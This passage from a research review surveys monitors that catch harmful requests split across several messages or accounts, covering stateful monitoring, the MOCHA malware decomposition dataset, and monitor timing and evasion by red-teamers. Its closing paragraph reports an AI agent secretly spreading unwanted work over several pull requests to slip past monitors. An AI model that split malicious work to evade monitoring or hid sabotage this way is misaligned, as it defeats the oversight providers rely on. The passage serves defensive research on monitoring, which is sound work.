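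DecompBench provides little evidence about harmful programs in particular. Kothamasu and colleagues generated its tasks from 101 handwritten templates, only five of which involve attacks on code or the software supply chain. Nearly half of the finished tasks involve financial crime or falsifying audit records. They also did not test a stateful monitor, so their results show how much a model loses without the request history, but not how much a monitor could recover by keeping it.

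### Reading the whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors with and without the conversation history. In their benchmark, the user sends all the parts in one conversation, and the agent carries out each part before receiving the next. The results below are for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The last two columns show results with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

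| What the monitor reads | AUC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, to judge what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, to judge the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call picks out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

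There is good evidence that the history helps. With it, the share of harmful conversations that the monitor missed fell from 21.6% to 4.4%, even though AUC rose only from 0.90 to 0.96.

Pramod and colleagues' monitor scored 0.90 from a single message, which is surprisingly high given that Brown and colleagues' guard model scored 0.60. The main reason is probably that their inputs differed. The guard model was given only a user's question, while the monitor was given the agent's own message, in which the agent announces and takes its next action. The agent has read the earlier requests, so its message can reveal what they are leading to, and some of the later actions are openly harmful.

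The tasks also differed. An agent that sends a fraudulent email has visibly done something wrong, while a factual question about biology may be the same whether a student or an attacker asks it. Brown and colleagues' harmless questions also covered the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so the topic could not be used to tell them apart.

Pramod and colleagues' monitor also had more chances to flag a conversation, because one message with a high enough score was sufficient, whereas Brown and colleagues scored each question separately. Finally, Gemma 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3. It isn't possible to tell from the two papers how much each difference contributed, but 0.90 is clearly not a typical score for filters that read only a user's latest message.

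### Flagging at the right time

A monitor can correctly flag a conversation yet be too late to prevent the harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a window in each harmful conversation, from when the agent first commits to a harmful step to when it carries out the user's overall goal. In split tasks, the median window is ten messages long.

The best monitor raised its first flag inside the window in only 49.5% of harmful conversations. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same conversations they tested on. Choosing them on separate conversations lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

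Most of the mistimed flags were early. I think the timing score overstates this problem, since a provider that wants to prevent harm should much prefer an early flag to a late one. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Many were on preparatory steps. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

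A provider that stops an agent while it is still preparing has weaker grounds for suspending the account and will presumably also interrupt some honest users whose work starts the same way.

The monitors had more trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Their verdicts apparently depended partly on how harmful the conversation sounded. A provider might want to know about a user who made such a request, but blocking the agent after it has refused achieves nothing.

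All of these conversations are artificial. One Gemma model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool, and language models labelled where the harm began. Two models that labelled the same 40 conversations agreed on the starting message in 67.5% of them. Nobody in the main tests was trying to evade the monitor, so Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores don't show how well it would work against someone who was.

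Rereading the history can also take a lot of compute. If a conversation has 100 messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages in total, compared with 100 for a monitor that reads each message once. The difference is smaller in practice because a monitor need not run after every message. Providers may also be able to use a smaller model. On the split tasks, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model.

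### Connecting different accounts

Remembering more of one conversation doesn't help if the user spreads the parts of a program over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic identified the espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The researchers built a monitor to do something similar automatically, while the requests are still arriving.

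An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embedding to group the request with similar ones from all users. Each group stores its most suspicious requests. If a new request looks suspicious, or if enough evidence has built up in its group, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Comparing a request with a limited number of groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Only a small fraction of requests need the language model's review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

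Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the system on exercises from hacking competitions, which an automated attacker had divided among many agent sessions. They mixed these sessions with ordinary traffic, mostly from coding agents. For the test, the monitor's policy forbade the exercises. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
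|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor was better in both settings, but it still missed about a third of attacks in the harder one. With a less strict threshold, it caught 85% of those attacks and refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor refused 9.0% to catch as many. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which would make the task even harder. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do better.

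Six testers spent two months trying to defeat the system. Unexpectedly, it also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt under different user names. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that stateful monitoring "does not solve" the problem, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

Grouping requests by content partly addresses account rotation, since the provider doesn't need to know that two accounts belong to the same person. But the provider has to keep and compare the conversations of unrelated customers, which is hard to reconcile with promises not to retain their data. Grouping also misses requests that the user sent to another company.

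### Malicious code in pieces

Very little of this evidence is about users trying to obtain a harmful program. Brown and colleagues tested factual questions, DecompBench consists mostly of office sabotage and fraud, and the hacking exercises require an agent to find a hidden answer. Most collections of malicious coding requests put the whole request in one message, so they add little. Of the indirect collections that Young and Moody describe, only one splits the malicious aim across requests, while the others rephrase or disguise it.

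*MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 10,000 prompts in 13 categories of malware, including ransomware, spyware and keyloggers, which record what a person types. About 3,600 of the entries are conversations that split a malicious program into as many as five requests.

Wahed and colleagues tested 19 models on single-message and split requests. None refused more than 27.5% of the split requests. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower on split requests than on single messages. The models usually failed to refuse split requests even though, unlike in DecompBench, they still had the earlier parts of the conversation when they answered.

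Splitting probably accounts for only part of the gap, because the split requests also used jailbreak wording, as did many but not all of the single messages. The models are also old. Still, the result is a useful warning that a model given the history may not use it.

Training can help with this. Wahed and colleagues trained nine open-weight models on MOCHA's prompts, mixed with ordinary programming tasks so that the models would not forget how to code. They report separate results for single and split requests for two of them, both from the Qwen2.5-Coder family:

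| Model | Single messages refused, before and after training | Split requests refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.8% → 72.9% | 4.9% → 18.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 68.2% → 90.3% | 14.1% → 62.7% |

Both models improved by 22 points on single messages, but the larger one improved far more on split requests. With only two models, the difference may be due to chance, though it fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a larger model benefited more from a user's history.

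The models seem to have learned more than the particular kinds of malware in their training data. Wahed and colleagues left out logic bombs, programs that do nothing until some condition is met. Training still raised the 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate for logic bombs from 38% to 71%, a slightly larger gain than for the categories it was trained on. However, the same process produced both the training and test prompts.

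Two tests on outside collections partly address that. On RMCBench, the nine models' average refusal rate rose from about 30% to 52%, but RMCBench doesn't split its requests. On a collection of harmful conversations not specific to code, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 52.5% to 77.5%. An independent set of malicious programs requested in pieces would be a better test, but together these results suggest that the training helps beyond MOCHA.

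Wahed and colleagues also tested a simple stateful filter. After each message, it joined everything the user had written so far and passed it to a classifier. Adding the filter to the untrained 14-billion-parameter model raised refusals from 60% to 69.5% on the main test and from 38% to 56% on logic bombs. Combining the filter with the training raised them to 91% and 77.5%. These scores cover both single-message and split requests, so some of the filter's benefit may have come from having a second check rather than from its record of earlier messages.

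How much these defences hinder honest users is mostly unknown. Training lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on standard programming problems only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.3%, and the filter did not change it. But those problems involve tasks like manipulating lists and strings, so a model could keep its full score and still refuse every security professional who asked for a port scanner over several messages. To measure such refusals, researchers would need long, legitimate security conversations to compare with the malicious ones.

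MOCHA has other limits. Wahed and colleagues wrote all the conversations in advance, so the simulated user never responds to what the model says. They used only English. They also did not run the code, so some of the answers they counted as harmful may not have worked.

Researchers reported in July 2026 that refusal rates measured in chat can substantially overstate how safe a coding agent is over a full programming session. *PRWeaver* (2026) tests automated code reviewers on malicious changes that arrive either whole or spread over several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. When the changes are spread out, a reviewer has an advantage over a filter on a coding assistant because it can read the earlier changes already in the project.

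Hills, Caspary and Stickland studied a similar problem in 2026, in which an AI agent secretly spread unwanted work over several pull requests. According to Pramod and colleagues, monitors that were only shown more of the history failed to catch it. The monitor that succeeded tracked how suspicion built up from one change to the next.
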